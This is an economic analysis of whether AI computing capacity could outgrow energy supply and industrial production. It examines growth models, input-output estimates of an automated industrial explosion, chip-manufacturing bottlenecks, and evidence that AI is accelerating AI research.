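Computers haven't automated all cognitive work, so either the 10¹⁴ operations per hour used in the middle rows is too low, or computing capacity isn't the main obstacle. That rate is about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, below the range Bara cites for language models. The last row instead uses a common estimate for the human brain. But the brain also controls the body, so the same estimate could apply to physical work, which would eliminate the difference between the two dates.

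The example therefore gives no reliable dates. Even a corrected version would leave out robots, because the example converts computing directly into physical work. Its 92 years are the time needed to obtain enough computing to control the robots, and exclude the time needed to build and power them.

Bara's assumption about substitution also matters. The example uses a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, so 22% annual growth in computing raises output by about 10% a year even while people still do all the physical work. If the elasticity of substitution were below one, the same shortage of physical work would hold output back much more.

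### How strong are the bottleneck arguments?

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examined nine objections to the idea that AI could raise economic growth above 30% a year, including regulation and scarce physical inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu found that none decisively ruled it out, and that arguments about physical limits often lacked an estimate of how much growth those limits would allow. They gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warned that energy, land and capital might be hard to expand quickly.

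One of their models treats AI systems as extra workers:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

L counts human and AI workers, K is other capital and A is the level of technology, which stays constant. The economy invests part of its output in both kinds of capital. Steady growth exceeds 30% a year if

saving rate > (cost of an AI worker ÷ $150,000)^0.7

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker costs $15,000, based on chip prices and the amount of computation a human brain performs. At that cost, the economy has to save 20% of its output, which many countries do. But an H100 chip, which performs about as many operations per second as they estimate the brain does, costs about $25,000. At that price, the required saving rate is 29%. If servers, buildings and power supply double the cost to $50,000, the rate rises to 46%, which few countries have reached.

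In this model's steady state, other capital grows as fast as the AI workforce. Growth of 30% a year therefore requires factories, vehicles and power stations to double every 2.6 years, nearly twice as fast as Chinese steel output at the height of its boom. The model lets investment buy them at a constant price, so it shows what explosive growth would require rather than whether industry could deliver it. (What industries must buy from one another limits how fast they can all expand.)

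Another of their calculations includes inputs that can't grow. If the returns to research stay at their estimated historical level, growth can still accelerate as long as these fixed inputs account for less than about 32% of production. Land and energy together probably account for less than that today. But the calculation holds their share constant, which implies an elasticity of substitution of one. With a lower elasticity, their share rises as everything else becomes plentiful, and could eventually pass 32%. In that case, growth might accelerate for years before scarce inputs slowed it.

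Erdil and Besiroglu are right to ask for numbers, and the earlier projection includes some for electricity. If AI absorbs nearly all the growth in the world's electricity supply by 2029, as projected, explosive growth is still possible, but only if that supply starts growing faster within a few years.

### Does energy use determine wealth?

The atmospheric scientist Timothy Garrett argues for a much stricter physical limit in *Can we predict long-run economic growth?* (2012). He defines the world's wealth as the sum of all past economic output, adjusted for inflation, and claims that energy use is always proportional to it. Between 1970 and 2009, the world used about 7.1 watts for every $1,000 of this wealth, at 2005 prices. The ratio's standard deviation was only 3%, although wealth and energy use both more than doubled. Garrett used this relationship to forecast that wealth, output and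 energy use would all grow about 2.2% a year over the following decade.

Garrett's claim is about accumulated output, not yearly output. Between 1970 and 2009, yearly output in Garrett's data more than tripled while energy use grew 2.2-fold, so the world produced more per joule at the end of that period than at the start.

Garrett's definition of wealth is unusual because it never subtracts anything, so a meal eaten in ancient Rome still counts in full. Garrett argues that past consumption kept civilisation going and so contributes to what exists now. But a total built up over centuries changes slowly and smoothly, as energy use also did in this period, so the ratio of wealth to energy use could stay fairly steady for 40 years without any law connecting them.

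Garrett's supposedly constant ratio of energy supply to wealth seems to have fallen by more than a tenth in later data. Garrett's figures imply wealth of about $2,300 trillion in 2009. Even if yearly output had stayed at its 2009 level, wealth would have reached about $3,100 trillion by 2025. Energy supply in 2025 was 600 exajoules, an average of 19 trillion watts, or 6.2 watts per $1,000 of wealth. Assuming output growth of 2.8% a year instead lowers the ratio to about 5.8. Differences in how statisticians count renewable electricity could explain part of the decline, but probably not all of it.

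Garrett also quotes Scher and Koomey's objection that economic systems aren't physical systems and economists shouldn't model them as if they were. He replies that civilisation is part of the physical universe. This is true, and it shows that production needs energy, but it doesn't show that production always needs the same amount.

Nordhaus takes nearly the opposite view, that energy and material needs per unit of output could fall as fast as production grows. His example is computing. The ENIAC, a 1940s computer, needed about 55 watts to perform one operation per second, while a modern desktop performs 10¹³ operations per second on 75 watts. This shows that Garrett's ratio need not be constant, but computing is the most favourable case Nordhaus could have chosen. No steelworks has improved nearly as much, and physics limits how far any process can improve.

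If Garrett were right, computing could still outgrow energy by becoming more efficient and taking electricity from other uses. But computing could make the world's wealth grow faster only if energy use also grew faster. For wealth to grow 20% a year, for example, total energy supply would have to double every 3.8 years, about as often as solar generation alone has doubled recently.

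## How fast could physical production grow if machines replaced workers?

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, investors can buy any number of factories, vehicles and power stations at a constant price. In practice, existing factories have to make the steel, motors and transformers for the new ones. If robots and AI did all the work, growth would depend mainly on how quickly the world's machines could make another set.

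### A two-industry economy

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which an economy with fixed production methods can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. As a simple example, suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. The table gives the capital each industry needs to raise its yearly output by one unit, including whatever its suppliers use up.

| | For one more unit of steel a year | For one more unit of machines a year |
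|---|---|---|
| Steel needed | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Machines needed | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each industry starts with an output of one unit a year, and both grow at a continuous rate g. Expanding both takes g × (0.5 + 0.4) units of steel a year and g × (0.3 + 0.6) units of machines. Both come to 0.9g, and the economy makes one unit of each, so

0.9g = 1, and g = 1.11 a year

At that rate, output doubles every seven and a half months. With more industries, the same condition becomes

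M × x = (1/g) × x

where M is the table of capital needs and x is the list of outputs. The number 1/g is the largest eigenvalue of M, the largest factor by which M can multiply a list of outputs without changing their proportions. For this table it is 0.9, so the von Neumann growth rate is 1 ÷ 0.9.

The economy reaches this rate only with the right mix of industries. If it made two units of steel for every unit of machines and both industries grew at the same rate, machines would run short. Growth would fall to 0.83 a year, and 42% of the steel would be left over.

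A steel industry that makes one unit a year needs 0.5 units of steel as capital, which it can produce in half a year. This payback time of 0.5 years limits steel output growth to 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2 a year, even if making machines takes no steel. The machine industry's payback time of 0.6 years gives a limit of 1.67 a year. The economy grows more slowly than either limit because each industry also has to supply the other.

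On the fastest path, both industries grow at the same rate. This remains true with hundreds of industries, so chips, electricity and steel would all double together. Computing could then outgrow energy only if chips performed more operations per joule (η in the identity C = f × P × η) or if the mix of industries changed (f).

If electricity generation doubled every year, computing's share of it stayed constant, and computing efficiency kept improving 1.4-fold a year, computing capacity would grow 2.8-fold a year. Computing capacity would still grow faster than electricity generation, but the gap would be much smaller than it is now. Computing capacity would double every eight months, compared with about nine months today, and electricity generation would double every twelve months, compared with about 24 years today.

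### The American economy without workers

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied von Neumann's method to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). His main data are the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what 398 industries bought from one another. He adds official figures on each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out, plus the public roads, water systems and power utilities that industry depends on. All this capital was worth about $34 trillion. He assumes that machines can do every job, that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017, and that the country doesn't trade. The growth rate then comes from

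x = A × x + D × x + g × B × x

Here x is again the list of outputs. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the supplies it uses, D the worn-out capital it has to replace, and B the capital it holds. All output goes to supplies, replacement and expansion, and none to consumption.

If robots and AI cost nothing and factories kept their current hours, the growth rate g would be 0.61 a year and output would double every 1.1 years. If factories ran around the clock, stopping only for maintenance, g would rise to 0.85 a year and output would double every ten months.

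Dividing output by capital gives a similar answer. American output was about $19.5 trillion in 2017, or 57 cents for each dollar of capital. Replacing worn-out capital takes several cents of that, so an economy that reinvested the rest would grow at a rate of about 50% a year. The actual economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of output and most investment only replaces old equipment, as Binder explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Building many more factories today would also be pointless, because nobody would be available to staff them.

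In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, while data centres would account for only 0.5%.

Coarser data for other rich countries give growth rates of 0.39 in Germany and 0.68 in France, compared with 0.54 for the United States on the same basis, so the result isn't peculiar to American industry. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude, from theory rather than numerical estimates, that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research.

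### What dollar figures can hide

The tables are in dollars, while the question is about tonnes and kilowatt-hours, but price levels alone don't distort the result. If the price of steel doubled in the two-industry economy, the table's first row would become 0.5 and 0.8 and its second row 0.15 and 0.6, but the largest eigenvalue would still be 0.9.

Averaging different products is a bigger problem. Suppose statisticians recorded steel and machines as one industry while the economy was making two units of steel for each unit of machines. The combined industry would need 0.87 units of capital per unit of output. That implies growth of 1.15 a year, which is faster than the economy could grow with any mix of the two. In Binder's data the error seems to go the other way, since tables with fewer industries give slightly lower growth rates. But even 398 industries are too few to reveal a shortage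 of a single product, such as a machine that only one company can make.

Shortages of cheap products can stop the production of expensive ones. According to the Hoover Institution's *Chokepoints and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, American carmakers came close to shutting down in 2025 when China withheld an essential input, and ran into trouble again later that year when China cut off a fairly simple type of chip. According to another Hoover Institution discussion, losing a cheap input can halt everything that uses it in the short run, but in the long run firms adapt and the loss is closer to what the input costs. Dollar tables are therefore a better guide to an economy that has been growing fast for some years than to one where that growth has just begun.

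Input-output forecasts have had one impressive success. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the tables, used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and by Binder's account he was right to within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy changed much less in those five years than an automated one would. Erdil and Besiroglu warned that predictions of explosive growth extrapolate models beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work, and their warning applies to input-output tables too.

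### What slows the doubling

The table shows Binder's growth rates per year as he adds one cost after another.

| Costs included (each row keeps those above) | Current hours | Doubling time | Around the clock | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: robots and AI are free | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
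| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, because it works almost every hour of the week. At $30 an hour, it earns back its price in six weeks. Computing costs even less per worker replaced. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers, which comes to $3,300 each. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate $15,000 for an AI worker, almost five times as much. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times what Binder assumes, output would double every 2.1 years at current hours.

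The computing cost is the less certain of the two. It depends on how many operations per second match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. At the top of that range, computing for one worker would cost about $330,000, or nearly five years' wages. Growth would then slow more than in the tenfold test.

Fast growth pushes miners into poorer deposits. Copper is the most worrying of the major metals. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% now, and supplying an economy five times as large would double the capital needed per tonne of copper. That increase would hardly affect the growth rate, because metal mining is a small part of the economy and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

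Oil matters more, because people have already extracted about half of the 3,100 billion barrels that Binder counts as recoverable, and building an economy five times as large with today's methods would use more than the remaining half. An automated economy would therefore have to electrify after a few doublings, or sooner to limit climate change. Binder estimates that, at the costs projected for 2030, a fully electric economy running around the clock could grow at a rate of 0.45 a year with solar panels and four-hour batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear power.

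Both figures are well below the 0.70 in the table, so the table understates the effect of giving up fossil fuels. If delays and consumption reduced the solar figure by the same proportion as the 0.70, output would double about every 3.4 years. Factories that run all night would also need more than four hours of storage.

**Delays.** A half-finished factory produces nothing, and this costs more in a fast-growing economy, where the same materials could have been multiplying elsewhere. If new capital starts working T years after the economy makes it, growth satisfies

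g = a × e^(−gT)

where a is the growth rate without delays. In the two-industry economy, a delay of six months cuts growth from 1.11 to 0.76 a year, and a delay of two years cuts it to 0.45.

Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Materials arrive throughout construction, so an average delay of six months means construction takes about a year. That is quick for a power station and far too quick for a chip factory, but the result is not very sensitive to these delays. With average delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, growth would still be 0.46 a year before allowing for depletion or consumption.

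These delays include the time it takes to make and build things, but not the time customers wait for their turn. Leaving out the wait is reasonable in steady growth, because suppliers expand along with their customers. But at the start of a boom, the wait can be most of the delay, as it has been for gas power stations because of the queue for turbines.

The effect of regulation on growth depends on whether it delays projects or limits their number. If every permit takes four years but regulators approve as many projects as developers propose, developers can apply early and output can keep doubling. If regulators can handle only a fixed number of projects a year, growth is no longer exponential. Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion without preventing it, because any state or country that allowed one would become vastly richer than its neighbours. xAI took advantage of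 differences in state regulation on a small scale when it put Colossus 2's turbines just across a state line. But ore deposits can't be moved to places with looser rules, and long power lines have to cross the jurisdictions between their two ends.

**Consumption.** By Binder's estimate, an economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods reaching consumers. China invested almost as large a share during its building boom, but its steel output took about three times as long to double. This was partly because some of that investment went into housing and roads, which don't make more factories, and because the new factories needed workers.

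Binder also argues that people would want far more goods than are produced today. Bringing everyone to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output doubled every 20 months, it would grow tenfold in five and a half years. Weak demand is therefore unlikely to prevent the first few doublings, but it could slow later ones unless governments and companies kept building to stay ahead of their rivals.

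Some tasks may still need people. Binder calculates that if one in twenty did, workers released from the other tasks could do these instead, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that the workers could learn the remaining tasks, which may be the hardest ones.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse interviews Binder. Vasco Grilo, introducing a repost of the interview, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible but thinks the analysis reveals very little about how likely it is. This is fair, because the tables show how fast machines could multiply if their owners wanted them to and nobody stopped them.

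### Methods chosen for robots

Companies in 2017 chose their methods when workers were expensive and capital was cheap. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that methods better suited to robots would raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, so output would double every four to eight months.

The best-supported change is to stop building things that only people need, such as offices, car parks and drivers' cabs. This alone raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Companies would also choose cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of a fast-growing economy for most of its life. The estimates for this second change are weak because Anthropic's AI model Claude supplied the limits on how far engineers could cut each kind of equipment, and no measurements support them.

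If robots made labour cheap, older production methods would become attractive again. For decades American companies have replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per tonne of steel. As a result, the growth rate that American methods would allow if labour were free has more than halved since 1947. With such cheap labour, a steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery would allow faster growth than one with five workers and a lot of machinery.

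### Two simpler estimates

Davidson and Hadshar reached similar figures without input-output tables in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They made two estimates of how long the stock of robots and factories would initially take to double with current physical technology and plentiful AI to direct it.

The first compares the capital in American manufacturing with the industry's annual output. The official figures cited for 2022 are $5.4 billion in capital and $2.6 billion in output, but both must be in trillions, which leaves the ratio unchanged. A single advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion, and Binder's total for all private buildings and equipment, from the same statistics agency, is about $27 trillion.

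At that ratio, manufacturers need 2.1 years to produce as much as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar take this as a doubling time of about two years, but new factories would start producing before the two years were up. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time is ln 2 × 2.1, or 1.4 years. However, the ratio leaves out mines and power stations, which need more capital per dollar of output than most factories. Davidson and Hadshar shorten their estimate to a year or less, mainly because they expect AI management to make factories two to four times as productive.

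The second estimate starts with a single robot. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and as well as the best workers, could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar raise this estimate to between one and two years, because rapid growth would soon use up the spare space in existing factories and building new ones quickly is expensive. They then lower it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They trust this estimate less than the first. Another weakness is that a robot's work is worth a human wage only while workers are scarce, and will sell for much less once robots are plentiful.

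Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first approach, so its agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The note also gives its overall conclusion as about a year in one place and a few years in another.

### Which industries reproduce most slowly?

Binder also calculated payback times for individual industries, assuming that plants run around the clock and that companies no longer build anything just for human workers. The table gives them for current technology and for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from solar panels.

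| Industry | Payback time now (years) | Growth limit (per year) | Payback time with solar (years) | Growth limit (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.111 | 9.0 | 0.011 | 89 |
| Electric power | 0.082 | 12.3 | 1.57 | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 12.6 | 0.079 | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 20.1 | 0.053 | 19.0 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 35.8 | 0.028 | 35.6 |
| Growth of the whole economy | | 1.15 | | 0.48 |

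Computing has the shortest payback time, about ten days, which would let it double every week if nothing else limited it. The calculation counts only the computing needed to produce more computing, for example to direct the robots that build data centres. It leaves out the time other industries need to supply the silicon, buildings and machine tools, so it doesn't show that chip factories could double in a week. Slow suppliers can limit an industry's growth even when its need for its own output doesn't.

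The limit for solar power is much more informative, because the whole economy's growth rate comes close to it. An electric economy built on today's solar panels can't grow faster than 0.64 a year, however good its other industries are, and Binder's full calculation gives 0.48. Electric power's payback time rises 19-fold in this economy, partly because electricity has to replace oil and gas, and partly because panels take a lot of energy to make and return it slowly.

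With current technology, making energy free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

### Are chip factories the real bottleneck?

An engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung chip factory is far less optimistic about computing. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* starts from an industry projection that the world's capacity to make advanced chips will grow 14% a year. The engineer estimates that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, even with capable humanoid robots, would raise that rate to only 17% or 18% over the next two to three years.

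Replacing workers would do little to speed up chip production because advanced factories already run almost automatically, and people mostly repair the machines. ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* also describes the industry as highly automated. The slow steps are physical. A silicon wafer can take months to pass through thousands of steps. Engineers typically need one to two years of trial production to reduce defects, because a change at one step can cause a fault hundreds of steps later. An extreme-ultraviolet machine from ASML takes four to five months to assemble and several more to set up.

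The engineer calls the central estimate a guess, and some of the supporting figures are unreliable. The article gives ASML's output as 65 machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. Only the yearly figure is close to the roughly 50 a year that ASML has been shipping. Two to three years is also roughly how long one chip factory takes to build, so the estimate doesn't tell us what a longer boom could achieve.

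Binder replies to such objections that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building extra capacity in advance. He is describing an economy already organised for fast growth, and he accepts that the tables may hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Lithography is a likely example, because the calculation assumes no trade and so treats ASML's machines as if American companies could make them by the methods they use for similar equipment. The engineer's argument is more convincing for the first few years, and Binder's after that.

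The 14% figure also shows how AI computing has grown so fast. AI companies have taken a rising share of advanced chip production, and that share has a ceiling, just like AI's share of electricity. Suppose AI already used all of this production, capacity grew 18% a year, and computing per wafer grew 1.4-fold a year (an illustrative figure borrowed from the growth in computing efficiency). AI computing would then grow 1.65-fold a year and double every 17 months. If chip factories expanded that slowly while other industries doubled every year, energy would grow faster than computing.

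### Solar panels that last a year

Ordinary solar panels last about 25 years, and most of their material serves to make them durable. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help make more panels. Binder therefore designed a solar power system that lasts a year and takes as little energy as possible to build.

The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. Its active layers are perovskites, crystals that can absorb sunlight in a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Batteries that work by rusting iron and reversing the process store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it up to 1,000 kilometres. Building all this takes about 0.9 megajoules for each watt of average output. The energy payback time is therefore

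900,000 joules ÷ 1 joule per second = 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days

Today's large solar installations take about a year to repay their energy. (How little energy the materials could take is a question for physics.)

The ten-day figure doesn't include the factories that make the parts. After adding these factories and the time it takes to build them, Binder finds the system could double every 16 days. Slow deliveries between factories could stretch this to about a month.

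Parts of the design, which Claude helped to develop, are unproven. No company mass-produces panels like these, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, although it would have to last a year. The perovskite layers need iodine and caesium, and known reserves of these would run out at around 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy supply. However, seawater contains more iodine, and other designs could avoid caesium.

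Even if the system worked perfectly, the 16 days would apply only to energy. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains, may be harder to reproduce quickly. If so, energy would no longer be the slower-growing side of the comparison.

### From today's economy to a fast-growing one

A doubling every year or so requires an economy that mostly makes machinery, metals and buildings. The American economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, so it would first have to change what it produces. Binder modelled this transition with a simplified table of 71 industries, choosing investments to reach the fastest-growing mix of output as soon as possible without letting consumption fall below its present level.

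Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity output grows much more slowly, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand. In Binder's summary, electricity output doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

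The first doubling takes 2.4 years if plants run around the clock and there are no delays. A savings rate of 50% and delays of about half a year raise this to 4.3 years. A savings rate of 30% and delays of a year raise it to just under seven years. Reusing existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because most are in use or, like houses, unsuitable.

Doubling in four years would still be faster than any large country's power industry has managed. China's electricity generation took 6.5 years to double at the height of the country's boom. Binder's four years also begin only once machines can do all the work and investors have started to build for it.

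During this transition, industries grow at different rates, so computing can outgrow energy by taking a larger share of it. In the earlier example, AI's share of the world's electricity rose from 1% to 9% in four years. If the electricity supply doubled over those four years, AI's share would reach only about 5%. If supply then doubled every two years, AI would take almost 13 more years to use all of it, compared with just over four if supply grew at its usual rate. If supply doubled every year, AI's share would shrink, even if computing kept growing as fast as it does now.

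## Would automation speed up computing before it speeds up industry?

Binder's transition begins only when machines can do every job. AI will probably take over research and design some years before it takes over mining and construction, so computing and industry could speed up at different times. Software research already seems to be speeding up, but that doesn't by itself add computing capacity, because better algorithms only get more out of existing chips.

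### Three feedback loops

In an intelligence explosion, AI capability grows faster and faster because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill divide this process into three loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Effect on computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and ways of using trained models | About three months, to train a new model | None |
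| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better tools for making them | Many months, to adapt factories and produce the new chips | More operations per chip |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years, to build the factories | More chips |

Software doesn't appear in the identity C = f × P × η. Better chip technology mainly raises computing efficiency (η). Extra chips raise C only if they get electricity, which requires a larger total supply (P) or a larger share of it for computing (f).

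Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the order the table lists them. AI companies have detailed records of their own software work and can test most changes on a computer. Chip engineers work in companies that AI developers don't control, often learn from senior colleagues, and have to run physical experiments. Automating chip production would also require capable robots. Delays also vary within each loop. Nvidia can often send a new design straight to production, whereas ASML has to build new machines and chip factories have to install them.

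A loop can speed up or fizzle out, depending on how much each doubling of research effort achieves. Suppose every doubling of total effort doubles the efficiency of AI software r times, and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The next doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one, but the more efficient AI supplies effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

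2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2 for r, which means that each doubling takes 11% less time. But the estimate's range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. At the low end, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and progress soon stalls.

The note gives software about a 50% chance of accelerating without help from the other loops, chip technology about 65%, and chip production about 80%. Chip production has the highest odds because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots. These odds are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict.

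### Is AI already speeding up software research?

The most direct evidence is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad index of AI tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

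Both numbers are uncertain. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Still, the estimate is higher than some specialists expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

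Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. AI capability depends on the computing used for training as well as on algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms also takes computing, because researchers have to test their ideas. If labour and experiments are equally important, then

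pace of discovery ∝ (labour)^0.5 × (computing for experiments)^0.5

Without extra computing, doubling the pace of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that AI must now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. The company's staff informally estimate a twelvefold speedup.

A shortage of chips could hold software back by limiting experiments. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same equal weights, no amount of labour could more than double the pace of discovery. If AI labour has made algorithms improve two to three times as fast at Anthropic, labour must replace experiments more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies. If it hasn't, something else caused part of the acceleration. According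 to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change at another company. By mid-August, AI agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, although they also had more computing. OpenAI expects computing to become a more important limit as AI removes other bottlenecks. The agents themselves use chips that could otherwise run experiments. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports daily bills of up to $23,000 in November.

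Measures of activity exaggerate the gain in productivity. Engineers at Anthropic were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the rise. Completed tasks are a better measure. By October, OpenAI's agents were finishing 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours without help, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

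AI is still weakest at deciding what to work on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found fast progress in the skills that AI research needs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI could complete in METR's original tests doubled every four months. But when METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. If people still have to choose the research directions, their time could become the bottleneck before chips do.

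Hardware shows no sign yet of a similar acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that newly sold computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and its growth may have slowed. This fits the expectation that software would accelerate first, but it is too early to rule out an effect on chips. A chip designed with AI's help in early 2026 would be unlikely to have reached data centres by the end of that year.

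### From better software to more hardware

Chip technology is the feedback loop most likely to make computing capacity grow faster than industry. If AI doubled the pace of chip research, the performance per dollar of AI chips would grow by a factor of 2.2 a year (1.49²) instead of 1.49. Even if companies stopped raising their spending, the capacity they bought would double every 10 months instead of every 21.

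Computing efficiency would grow about twofold a year instead of 1.4-fold. In the earlier example, this would postpone by more than a decade the date when AI could use all the world's electricity. The new chips would also soon make up most of the stock.

The case for computing speeding up first is optimistic, because AI can speed up circuit design far more than it can shorten the months a wafer spends in the factory or the trial production that removes defects. Forethought reports that each doubling of all inputs to hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings of performance per dollar. But those inputs include laboratories and test equipment, which AI can't copy like a program.

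The chip-production loop is part of industry. Chip factories need concrete, purified silicon, machine tools and power, and robots would have to supply all of these as well as build the factories. Chip factories also take longer to build than many other plants. Automation therefore wouldn't obviously increase the number of chips sooner than the number of turbines or trucks.

### Why industry might accelerate later

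In an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, so physical production grows faster and faster. Forethought argues that this would start later and proceed more slowly than the intelligence explosion. The argument has three premises, some stronger than others.

**AI will automate physical tasks later than cognitive ones.** Evidence from AI companies supports this, since their agents already do a large share of software research. But industry could speed up before robots replace workers. AI could watch factory workers through cameras and tell them what to do next. Forethought estimates that better instructions could double workers' output, better management could triple it, and former office workers could double the manual workforce. Together these would raise physical output about tenfold, which over a decade is growth of 26% a year.

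This estimate looks too high. Aluminium smelters and many power stations already run day and night, so better management can't triple their output. Well-run companies often also have better equipment, which AI can't provide by giving instructions. And most of the world's workers already do manual work, so there are too few office workers to double the manual workforce.

**Robots clearly improve more slowly than AI software, but not clearly more slowly than AI chips.** Forethought estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robots take one to four years. The estimate for chips falls within the range for robots, so the premise that robots improve more slowly than AI is weak for hardware. One Goldman Sachs estimate implies that robot costs recently fell 40% a year, slightly faster than the cost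 of AI computing, though the bank had earlier forecast a fall of only 15% to 20%.

**Factories take longer to build than AI systems take to train.** Training takes about three months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a lead time of one to three years for power stations and advanced factories, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in ten months. Once a model exists, its owner can run millions of copies on existing chips, but manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. If that stock doubled every year, it would take ten years to reach 100 million.

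This premise is strong, but it compares factories with software. Companies need new chips, and eventually new chip factories, to expand computing capacity. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect AI capability to accelerate before industry, but a weaker reason to expect computing capacity to do so.

### How learning could make growth accelerate

With fixed technology, automated factories would grow at a constant rate. If the cost of making robots and machinery halves, the same factories can produce twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. How quickly growth accelerates depends on k, the number of times production has to double before costs halve.

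Suppose growth starts at a rate that would double output in one year, and the rate doubles after every k doublings of output. The first k doublings take k years, the next k take half as long, and so on:

k + k/2 + k/4 + … = 2k years

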